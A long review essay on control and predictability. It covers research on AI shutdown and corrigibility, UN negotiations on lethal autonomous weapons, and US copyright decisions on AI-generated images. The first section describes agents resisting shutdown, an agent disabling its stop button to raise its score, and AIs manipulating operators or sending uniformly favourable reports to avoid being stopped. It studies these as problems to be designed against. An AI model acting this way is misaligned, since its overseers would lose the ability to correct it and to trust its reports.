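Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents than the expected-utility maximisers of Soares and colleagues. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. More patient agents will also sacrifice more now to influence the button later, which is a problem because useful agents need patience. Thornley treats the theorems as a guide for designers, since an agent that can be trusted not to interfere with the button must violate at least one of the conditions.

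Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might take an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, or might simply care about doing as people ask. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but a weaker reason to trust a stop button. It relies on the agent believing people or caring about what they want, and those may be what has failed when someone needs to press the button.

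*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up the condition that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose you choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, but always choose mint chocolate chip over plain mint. If your preferences were complete, you would also always choose mint chocolate chip over pistachio. If they are incomplete, you might still choose between those two at random. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between "lives" of different lengths. The agent would prefer some lives to others of the same length, but no improvement to a life, however large, would make the agent prefer it to a longer or shorter one.

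With some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. It won't give anything up to delay shutdown, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. Thornley thinks this property is easier to train than a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. An agent would have to learn, for example, that it may avoid shutdown by pleasing the user but not by manipulating the user.

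One worry is that other parties could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades, leaving it to pay for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Engineers only need this to be possible, even though some philosophers consider it irrational.

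Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life and hides its earlier choices from it, so its best option is to choose at random. They reran some of their experiments with language models after finding that the order of the options had partly driven the results. The October 2026 update covers four models with roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means an even split between short and long lives, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 for conventionally trained models. The trained models still nearly always picked the best result available for the length they chose.

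A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one prompt, a model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9, for an average of 5.1. If it spends time on a script, the chance of a late shutdown rises to 75%, but the scores drop to 1 and 7, for an average of 5.5. An agent of Thornley's kind would refuse, because the script lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late. Compared with conventional training, the new method reduced the share of answers that made this kind of trade by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the benefit of doing so was small. These are real improvements, but the models were choosing between written options and couldn't disable anything.

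Thorstad's main objection to the method is how much it makes an agent give up. In a game where an agent can collect one coin in a short life or press a button to live longer and collect a thousand, a perfectly neutral agent takes the short life half the time, and the loss grows with the number of coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. They don't score an agent on its total number of coins because it would then learn to prefer longer lives and might resist shutdown. They also expect the method to leave agents useful in deployment, where an agent usually can't simply choose when it is shut down because the timing depends on chance.

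### Putting correction ahead of the task

Another approach ranks obedience above the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates the safety terms in an agent's goal from the reward for its task, and ranks them so that a higher term always outweighs the ones below it. The file-deleting agent disabled its button because doing so raised its expected score from 350 to 395 points. Under this kind of ranking, no gain in task points would outweigh the safety terms. Nayebi's proof allows for some error in what the agent has learned.

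The same work also shows that no general procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will stay safe, though one can check a limited number of steps. Even the narrow prediction that an agent will keep accepting correction therefore has limits once someone has tampered with the agent.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas in a game where the agent can block or cause its own shutdown. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, as in Nayebi's ranking. One of the paper's requirements is that the agent's preferences about its task and about shutdown don't depend on each other.

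Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would do useful work because its overseers asked for it, and no separate goal would compete with their corrections. A slightly flawed agent of this kind would still have reason to help people find and fix the flaw. But the approach depends entirely on whether the agent has learned the right idea of correction and on who gets to give it instructions.

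The opposite extreme is an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues feared that such an agent would behave badly to provoke its programmers into shutting it down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes using this goal as a safety measure by placing the AI inside two boxes, with a shutdown button between them. An AI that became able to break out of the inner box would press the button before it could do anything worse. The attempted proof assumes that the AI doesn't gain the ability to escape both boxes at once and that it presses the button immediately. The people in charge could also ignore the warning and continue anyway.

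### Obeying the stop command while steering the overseer

An agent can obey every stop command and still make sure that it rarely receives one, so an auditor who tested only its obedience would miss the problem. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a human operator wants to shut an AI down half the time. Without manipulation, the operator requests shutdown exactly when they want it. If the AI manipulates them, they may not request shutdown even when they want it. An AI with utility indifference chooses to manipulate, because that brings more reward in the cases where no request comes, and then does whatever the operator says. The operator's average utility is −¼, which is worse than if they had shut the AI down at the start.

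The vigilance condition rules out this case, because the manipulated operator fails to stop the agent when they should. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it allows other kinds of manipulation, as long as the agent does enough good to make up for them. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could also change what people want, because vigilance measures outcomes by the human's utility and puts little constraint on how the human came to have it.

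The three conditions leave a gap even when nobody's wishes change. In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. If the agent knows which case it is in but sends the same favorable report every time, the expected value of continuing given that report is 7, so an overseer can meet the vigilance condition without ever stopping the agent. The agent is obedient, and shutting it down has a value of 0, so it meets all three conditions. With honest reports, the overseer could stop the agent in the bad cases and raise the expected value to 9. The agent can therefore avoid shutdown by withholding information, which Carey and Everitt say a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't do. This is possible because they guarantee only that the human won't lose on average.

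Soares and colleagues expect a penalty for deception to fail if the agent still gains from misleading people, because the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing people's beliefs that don't count as deception under the definition used. They would rather remove the incentive to mislead, as their second requirement implies. That requirement is about what an agent attempts, whereas Carey and Everitt define control by behaviour, partly because people can test behaviour without access to an agent's internals.

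In practice, a company that gives its staff a stop button also needs to give them a source of information that the agent doesn't control. If the agent that deletes the files also writes the only log of what it deleted, the night staff can stop it at any moment but have to rely on that log to know when they should. A separate record of each deletion, which the agent can't edit, would let them judge that for themselves.

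## Weapons rules: anticipated effects, human judgement and deactivation

Nobody can undo the destruction a weapon causes, so people have to control the weapon before or during the attack. Since 2014, governments have debated how much control over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, must come before launch and how much must remain afterwards. The debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs.

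### The origin of "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a paper on British policy, it called for a rule that individual attacks must be under such control. According to a memorandum later that year, the people who plan and carry out an attack need enough information about the target area, why the system has proposed a target, and the weapon's effects in that place. Someone must also start the attack by a positive action, and the people involved must be accountable for the outcome.

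The word "individual" matters here because if a month of strikes across a province counted as one attack, a single approval on the first day would count as control over all of them.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea for CCW delegates in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They begin with two premises that they expect most people to accept. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer says so, without understanding the situation, doesn't provide control. They then list four elements:

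- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

This definition requires both prediction and intervention. A strict reading would exclude many ordinary weapons. A homing missile that flies for forty seconds and accepts no signals after launch can be highly predictable, but nobody can intervene once it is in the air.

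Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a less demanding definition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). It requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must also make effective control possible. The definition does not require a way to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre wanted it to fit the weapons militaries already use, including unguided bombs, which can't be recalled once dropped.

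The roboticist Noel Sharkey took the opposite approach and ranked arrangements by what the human does at the time of the attack. *Staying in the Loop* (2016) distinguishes five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
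4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepts the first level and, under strict conditions, the second. He rejects the third because people tend to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. The fourth is worse because a short deadline strengthens that tendency and leaves no time to question the suggestion.

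The third and fourth levels both let the overseer veto an attack, but if the overseer does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep, attacks go ahead only at the fourth level. The Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003, had an automatic mode that worked like the fourth level. So a rule that requires only "a veto" doesn't specify whether silence counts as refusal or consent.

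Sharkey's conditions also treat unexpected events differently from definitions that rely on prediction. At the first level, the commander must be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, and must have a way to suspend or abort it quickly. On this view, people don't need to foresee everything, because the commander is still watching the attack and can stop it.

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon, and that people can exercise judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it manually.

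The directive is more specific about design than the word "appropriate" suggests. Weapons must function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. They must complete their engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions or, if they can't, stop or ask the operator for more input. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles, from a review by senior officials, provided that operators can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. For these weapons, the Pentagon accepts the ability to intervene in place of some advance scrutiny.

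### Why the law of war pulls towards prediction

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, the lawfulness of an attack depends largely on what the attacker could foresee. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the main rules. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, and the protocol also forbids methods of attack whose effects cannot be limited as it requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing means that minimise civilian harm. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, but the core of these rules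 also binds them as customary law.

Proportionality is the clearest case of a legal test based on forecasts. If a commander reasonably expects a strike on a depot to harm nobody, the strike may be lawful even if it kills a family sheltering there. An attack expected to kill twenty civilians for a trivial advantage is still unlawful if they all happen to have left. Someone who could not form any expectation about a weapon's effects could not apply the rule.

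The forecast doesn't have to be detailed, however. An artillery crew can't predict exactly where a given shell will land, but it can estimate the danger to a school 150 metres from the aim point. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share that lands more than *r* metres away is 0.5 raised to the power (*r*/50)². The share that lands more than 150 metres away is then 0.5⁹, or about one shell in 500.

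A weapon that picks its own targets makes this estimate harder, because its errors needn't cluster around an aim point. If it mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military radar, it may strike the transmitter wherever it finds one. Commanders can still reduce the danger by restricting where and for how long the weapon searches. Suppose that, in every 100 square kilometres, a transmitter that the weapon would mistake for a radar switches on once every ten hours on average. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours has about a 63% chance of encountering at least one. If it searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour, the chance falls to about 1%. The smaller area and shorter time account for the whole reduction, since the weapon is no better at recognising radars and its operators know no more about how it works.

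IHL can require attackers to intervene in an attack as well as foresee its effects, which people sometimes overlook. Article 57 of the protocol requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is of little use if nobody can see the target after launch. The facts the commander relied on have much longer to change during a ten-hour search than during the seconds an unguided shell is in flight.

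### The landmine

The ICRC uses the anti-personnel mine to separate knowledge of how a weapon works from knowledge of what it will do. The mine's mechanism is predictable, but that guarantees little about its effects. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws a related distinction between technical and operational predictability. The first concerns whether a system performs a task as well as it did in testing or earlier use. The second concerns how far people can anticipate its individual actions. For example, a drone that maps a network of tunnels may have an excellent test record, but nobody can say exactly what it will do underground because nobody knows what it will find there.

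A mine with a reliable fuse has near-perfect technical predictability but very poor operational predictability, since its victim could be a soldier, a farmer or a child. A better fuse wouldn't make the victim more predictable. Autonomous weapons share this feature. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) cites a description in which the weapon applies force to a general "target profile", so the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place.

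The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines, while a 1996 protocol to the CCW limits how long some mines stay dangerous. Under the protocol, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or guns must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 5,000 such mines, it can expect at most 500 to remain after 30 days and at most five to work after 120 days. The army can't predict who the mines will hurt, but it knows roughly when the danger will end. That knowledge doesn't protect a farmer who returns to the field in the second week, which is why many states preferred the ban.

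The same choice arises in the debate over autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to ban those that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is also how the Ottawa treaty defines a mine.

### The UN text of December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS has negotiated a document that its Chair called a rolling text because it changed from session to session. *Rolling text* (2025), the December version, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". It includes measures that correspond to each of the three definitions.

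The text's strongest language concerns prediction. It prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met. A mine's effects on whoever steps on it are easy to anticipate, but an army that scatters mines along a village path has not limited who that will be. States should also ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area, and the number of engagements it may undertake on its own. These restrictions help commanders predict the limits of a weapon's effects. For example, a weapon permitted two engagements can make at most two wrong ones, however badly it recognises targets.

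Under the clause on intervention, states should make sure that people can switch a weapon off in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer is enough. A weapon that switches itself off after six hours satisfies the clause even if nobody can stop it before then. The timer limits how long the weapon operates, which gives the commander the same kind of assurance as a self-destructing mine.

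The rules provide only a narrow veto, under which states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A person must therefore agree before a weapon that targets tanks starts targeting trucks, but nobody has to approve the attack on any particular tank.

The text could hardly have required approval of every attack, because it defines LAWS as weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon that waits for approval each time falls outside the definition. Requiring approval for all LAWS would have meant banning them, which Article 36 might welcome but the major military powers would not accept. The lack of such a requirement is therefore weak evidence that governments consider approval unnecessary for control.

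### What survived in September 2026

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, after a week in which several clauses changed or disappeared. Of these, the most relevant to prediction was paragraph 39(c), which was in the Chair's draft by July. According to the ICRC, it required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in their operation. The December text doesn't contain the word "predictable". The ICRC urged states to keep paragraph 39(c), along with paragraph 32, which banned weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 36, on human judgement and control.

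The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records disagreement among delegates about what predictability would require. Australia proposed qualifying terms such as "predictable" with a word like "adequately", reasoning that a weapon must be predictable enough to inform human judgement. Singapore agreed, noting that other delegations kept asking what standard applied. The United Kingdom also wanted a qualifier and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine considered the requirement common sense, since any responsible commander wants a reliable, predictable weapon.

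The Chair tried to save the paragraph in a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Peru welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted a day later removed every reference to all four concepts, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support.

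The more general requirement to anticipate effects fared better. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Group that it understood the near-final text's formulations using "must", including paragraph 32, to reflect existing obligations. The Chair later summarised the adopted report for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement with details of how people exercise it, and a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances.

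The Group probably kept the practical measures too. At the start of the week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked states to keep the parts of paragraph 36 on operational limits, changes to mission parameters and deactivation. The organisation's later account of what the Group cut mentions none of these parts.

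| Clause | Kind of control | Position by 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use where effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Bounded prediction | Probably kept |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements | Bounded prediction | Probably kept |
| Timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct mechanism | Intervention, or a time limit | Probably kept |
| Human approval for changes to mission parameters | Veto over changes, not over attacks | In the text on the last afternoon |
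| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Prediction of the system's behaviour | Added by July, then removed |
| Human approval of each attack | Veto | Not in the December text |

If this reconstruction is right, the states kept the duty to foresee and limit the effects of an attack but not a separate duty to make the weapon itself predictable. An operator can meet one of these duties without meeting the other. If a drone behaves erratically but has fuel for only ten minutes and flies over an empty stretch of sea, its operator can anticipate and limit the effects well enough, although nobody can predict its movements. That operator might comply with paragraph 32 but violate 39(c). A weapon that strikes every vehicle of a certain shape is highly consistent, but if it is used in a town where ambulances have that shape, its operator might violate paragraph 32 while complying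 with 39(c).

The change still has a drawback, because limits on area and time work only if the weapon stays within them, and someone has to establish beforehand that it will. A commander who sends the erratic drone over the empty sea needs to be sure that it won't fly to the coast. The deleted paragraph would have addressed this directly. The adopted text leaves it to legal reviews and to the more general requirement that people can understand the effects.

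The text also lost provisions less directly related to control. On 3 September the Chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Austria later told the preparatory committee that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says the adopted text also omits earlier references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons.

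An earlier deletion had more to do with prediction. The ICRC points out that the December text restricted LAWS to military targets and the July draft did not. The ICRC wants LAWS used only against objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time a weapon reaches it. A tank is very unlikely to change in that way, so the restriction would let a commander reliably predict whether the target will still be lawful, however unpredictable the weapon's route to it.

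The definition of LAWS also raises a question about what people know in advance. The Chair explained that a commander who picks out a particular formation has chosen a "specific group of targets", whereas a commander who names a class of targets leaves the weapon to select which members to attack. The difference is like that between aiming at a column of tanks and laying a mine for any tank that passes. Weapons that select targets from a class remain within the definition.

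EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) identifies a further difficulty, which arises because the adopted definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together". In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the components that find a target, confirm it and strike it may differ from one attack to the next. It may then be impossible to say beforehand which components make up the weapon, and tests of one combination may reveal little about another.

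"Meaningful" has almost disappeared from the official language, although Mexico still used it in the September debate. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Human Rights Watch had asked the Group to use "human" with both "judgment" and "control", but the Chair and Türkiye refer to "control and human judgment". Under that wording, a state could argue that a geographic limit built into the weapon counts as control even if no person can do anything after launch.

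The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says states agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could have blocked a stronger result.

### How much prediction, and who decides

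The ICRC makes the strongest case for a legal requirement of prediction. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An attacker has to decide whether an attack is lawful before launching it, and can't do so responsibly without some idea of what the weapon will do. If the weapon acts faster than anyone can react, that decision may be the only one a person makes. The ICRC also asks for limits on area, time and targets, and for human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, so it doesn't treat prediction as the whole of control. In its 2026 paper it says adequate predictability helps make human control meaningful, which suggests that predictability is a condition of control rather than its definition.

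Alan Schuller, a military lawyer, defends a narrower standard in *At the Crossroads of Control* (2017). He argues that people must be able to reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with IHL, but needn't be able to predict anything else about it. For example, a drone may take any route and attack lawful targets in any order. A person also needn't interact with the weapon shortly before it strikes, because people can control it through its programming and the limits they place on its powers.

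"Reasonable predictability" fits the artillery example well, since the crew knows how widely the shells will spread, though not where each will land. It works less well when an enemy is trying to fool the weapon. An enemy who discovers that a drone mistakes buses for troop carriers can park troop carriers among buses, and the drone's past record then becomes a poor guide to what it will hit. Schuller would presumably answer that the operator can no longer reasonably predict compliance and must stop using the drone. But someone first has to find out that conditions have changed, which requires the continued monitoring that prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

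Others argue that weapons might comply with the law better without a person's approval. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave more humanely than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger and do not have to shoot first to protect themselves. A weapon that learns might improve further with experience. Russia similarly told the preparatory committee that LAWS can significantly reduce the negative impact of their use in the context of humanitarian law.

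This argument is weaker against approval than it first appears. A person who approves or refuses the attacks a weapon proposes can't add new ones. If the weapon proposes 100 attacks, four of them on civilians, even a careless reviewer who refuses only one of the four reduces the number of unlawful attacks from four to three. Approval can make compliance worse only indirectly, for instance if the designers rely on the reviewer and build the weapon less carefully, or if the delay makes the information out of date. If a reviewer approves a strike on a truck at noon and the weapon arrives two minutes later, children may be standing beside the truck by then. The sensible remedy is to let the weapon abandon an approved attack and still require approval.

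The December text calls for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A weapon that learns in use and updates its recognition of tanks every hour could in principle need a legal review every hour. If it updates without one, the version in the field is no longer the version whose tests justified its use. Even if the updates made the weapon more accurate on average, a commander judging a particular attack would need to know where it is still likely to make errors.

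Speed is a better argument against requiring approval everywhere. If a ship detects a missile ten kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, its crew has about 33 seconds to respond. A person who must approve each shot may be too late. But the ship's gun fires only at fast objects coming towards it, usually over open water, and the crew can switch it off when a friendly aircraft approaches. A drone that searches a city for a particular kind of vehicle has none of these safeguards, though a person usually has more time to look at the target.

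Russia concludes from such differences that states should decide for themselves on the "specific forms and methods" of control. Türkiye similarly denies that the September text requires constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. They are right that one procedure can't suit both the ship and the city. But a rule can require a result and leave the method open. The limits on self-destructing mines, for example, set a failure rate without prescribing a fuse. If each state also chooses the result, other states have no standard for checking its claim to be in control. Austria warned the committee about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and the clause on deactivation can already be read in two ways. One government may take it to require a working radio link, and another may install a six-hour timer.

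## Copyright rulings: predictable output as the mark of authorship

Since 2022, people have asked the U.S. Copyright Office to register pictures they made by typing descriptions, or prompts, into an AI image generator. Unlike diplomats, who can agree on wording that each government interprets differently, the Office has to decide each application one way or the other. It has done so largely by asking how much control the person had over the picture.

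Control matters here because copyright covers expression, not ideas. Anyone may paint an opera set in space, but each painter owns only their own depiction, so someone has to work out who chose the details. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over one such picture, quotes the Supreme Court's description of an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

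They also cite three cases that don't involve AI. A man who assembled a series of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them could be the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. A home builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished architectural drawings was not their author either, even though he could have refused them.

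### A photograph of Oscar Wilde

The Supreme Court first considered copyright in photographs in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph merely reproduces whatever is in front of the camera and so has no author. The Court held that this photograph did have an author, because Sarony had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and evoked the expression on Wilde's face.

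Sarony made all these choices before the exposure and could do nothing more once the shutter opened, so the case supports the view that a person can have control without being able to intervene while the process runs. It gives only limited support to prediction as the test, because the Court credited Sarony for arranging the scene rather than foreseeing the picture. He could look at the scene and know roughly what the photograph would show, but so could a visitor standing behind him, and nobody would call the visitor its author.

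### From unpredictability to lack of control

The Copyright Office relied on prediction more directly in 2023, in a letter about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kristina Kashtanova had written the text and generated the images with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and said they had used "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office let Kashtanova keep the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of text and images, but not in the images themselves. It reasoned that Midjourney differs from other tools artists use because users can't predict what it will produce. An illustrator using a Photoshop brush, by contrast, knows roughly what mark it will leave.

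Two years later the Office changed its emphasis. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises the Office's position that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas" and that unpredictable outputs are evidence of too little control. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) illustrates this with a detailed prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system supplied the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt didn't mention, and added an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper. But when the Office discusses artists who use chance, it says the issue is the degree of human control rather than the predictability of the outcome.

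The later position is better. Many image generators start from random noise, which is determined by a number called a seed. Someone who reruns a model with the same prompt, seed and settings will normally get the same picture. On the second run they can therefore predict every detail of the cat, but they determine no more of it than they did on the first. If the first run didn't make them an author, it would be odd if the second did.

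### Allen's 624 prompts

The lawsuit concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image by Jason Allen that won a prize at a Colorado state fair. Allen applied to register it in September 2022 without mentioning AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. Allen refused, saying that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. He described only what the prompts covered, such as the subject, tone, colours, composition and era.

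According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced a grid of four images. He used a feature that generates four variations of a chosen image, and eventually accepted one picture, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software. Romano Law, citing court filings, says the work took more than 100 hours. The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. He wanted to register the whole picture, and the Office refused the application three times before he sued in September 2024.

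The government relies heavily on Midjourney's own instructions to users, which recommend short, simple sentences and warn that Midjourney doesn't understand grammar as people do. A request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce an image with a cake, and Midjourney randomises anything the user leaves out. The government also cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which yielded twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the colour of the owl's eyes, and a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears, which yielded several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing, and at least one that looked unhappy.

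The bunnies are stronger evidence than the owl pitchers. The owl prompt didn't mention eyes, so the differences show only that it left a lot open. The bunny prompt specified low ears, and Midjourney didn't produce them. But both prompts were short and written by other people. Allen's may have been much more specific, although the government argues that any written description of so complex an image would omit important elements. Running his final prompt a hundred times and counting how often the features he asked for appear would test this directly. Allen made that impossible by keeping the prompt secret, which is a good reason not to give him the benefit of the doubt.

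Allen replies that *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* reflects many creative choices and that the Office is holding him to a standard it has never applied to photographers. In a passage quoted in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), he adds that courts have never refused photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over specific results. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) also quotes his claim that "unintentional and unforeseen results are a cornerstone" of copyrightable works.

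The government accepts that randomness doesn't rule out copyright, but treats it as evidence of how much of the picture came from Midjourney. It also points out that photographers don't own everything in their photographs. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a court held that a photographer's copyright didn't cover a father and daughter's piggyback pose, their clothes, or the church behind them.

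Both sides also claim support from Sarony. Allen cites an article according to which Sarony's assistants staged the scene and operated the camera. The government calls this irrelevant because the Court didn't consider it. That is legally correct, but if the article is right, Sarony, the standard example of an author who arranged everything himself, worked partly by telling others what to arrange.

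The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and the court had apparently not ruled by early December. A victory for Allen might also settle less than people hope, because he has to show that the Office acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. IP & Media Law Updates observes that a court could simply tell the Office to look more closely at the facts.

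*Thaler v. Perlmutter* doesn't answer the question, because Stephen Thaler listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of a picture and claimed no human contribution. An appeals court held in 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

### Accepting and rejecting whole pictures

Allen could reject any image, but the U.S. Copyright Office doesn't think this helps his claim, since at each stage he could only accept a whole image or start over. Its 2025 report compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice and rejects "authorship by adoption", the idea that people become authors of an output by choosing it as their own. People can still hold copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of several outputs, as Kashtanova does.

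Choosing a whole picture counts for so little partly because the choice conveys little information. At four images a time, 624 prompts produce 2,496 images. Choosing one of them conveys about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish 2,048 possibilities. A painter makes far more decisions than that in painting a single face. Effort doesn't change this. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes a cartoon character, Tung Tung Sahur, whose creator made it with seven prompts in 15 minutes. On the Office's view, those seven prompts and Allen's 624 fail for the same reason.

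But this arithmetic treats each grid as independent, when choices can build on each other. If someone picks one of four variations, asks for four variations of that one, and repeats this ten times, they have followed one of about a million possible paths. Pigeon breeders get remarkable results in a similar way, by selecting birds rather than designing them. The government says nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true, but Allen had seen the earlier results when he wrote the last prompt and had presumably learned something from them, though nobody can tell how much without seeing the prompts.

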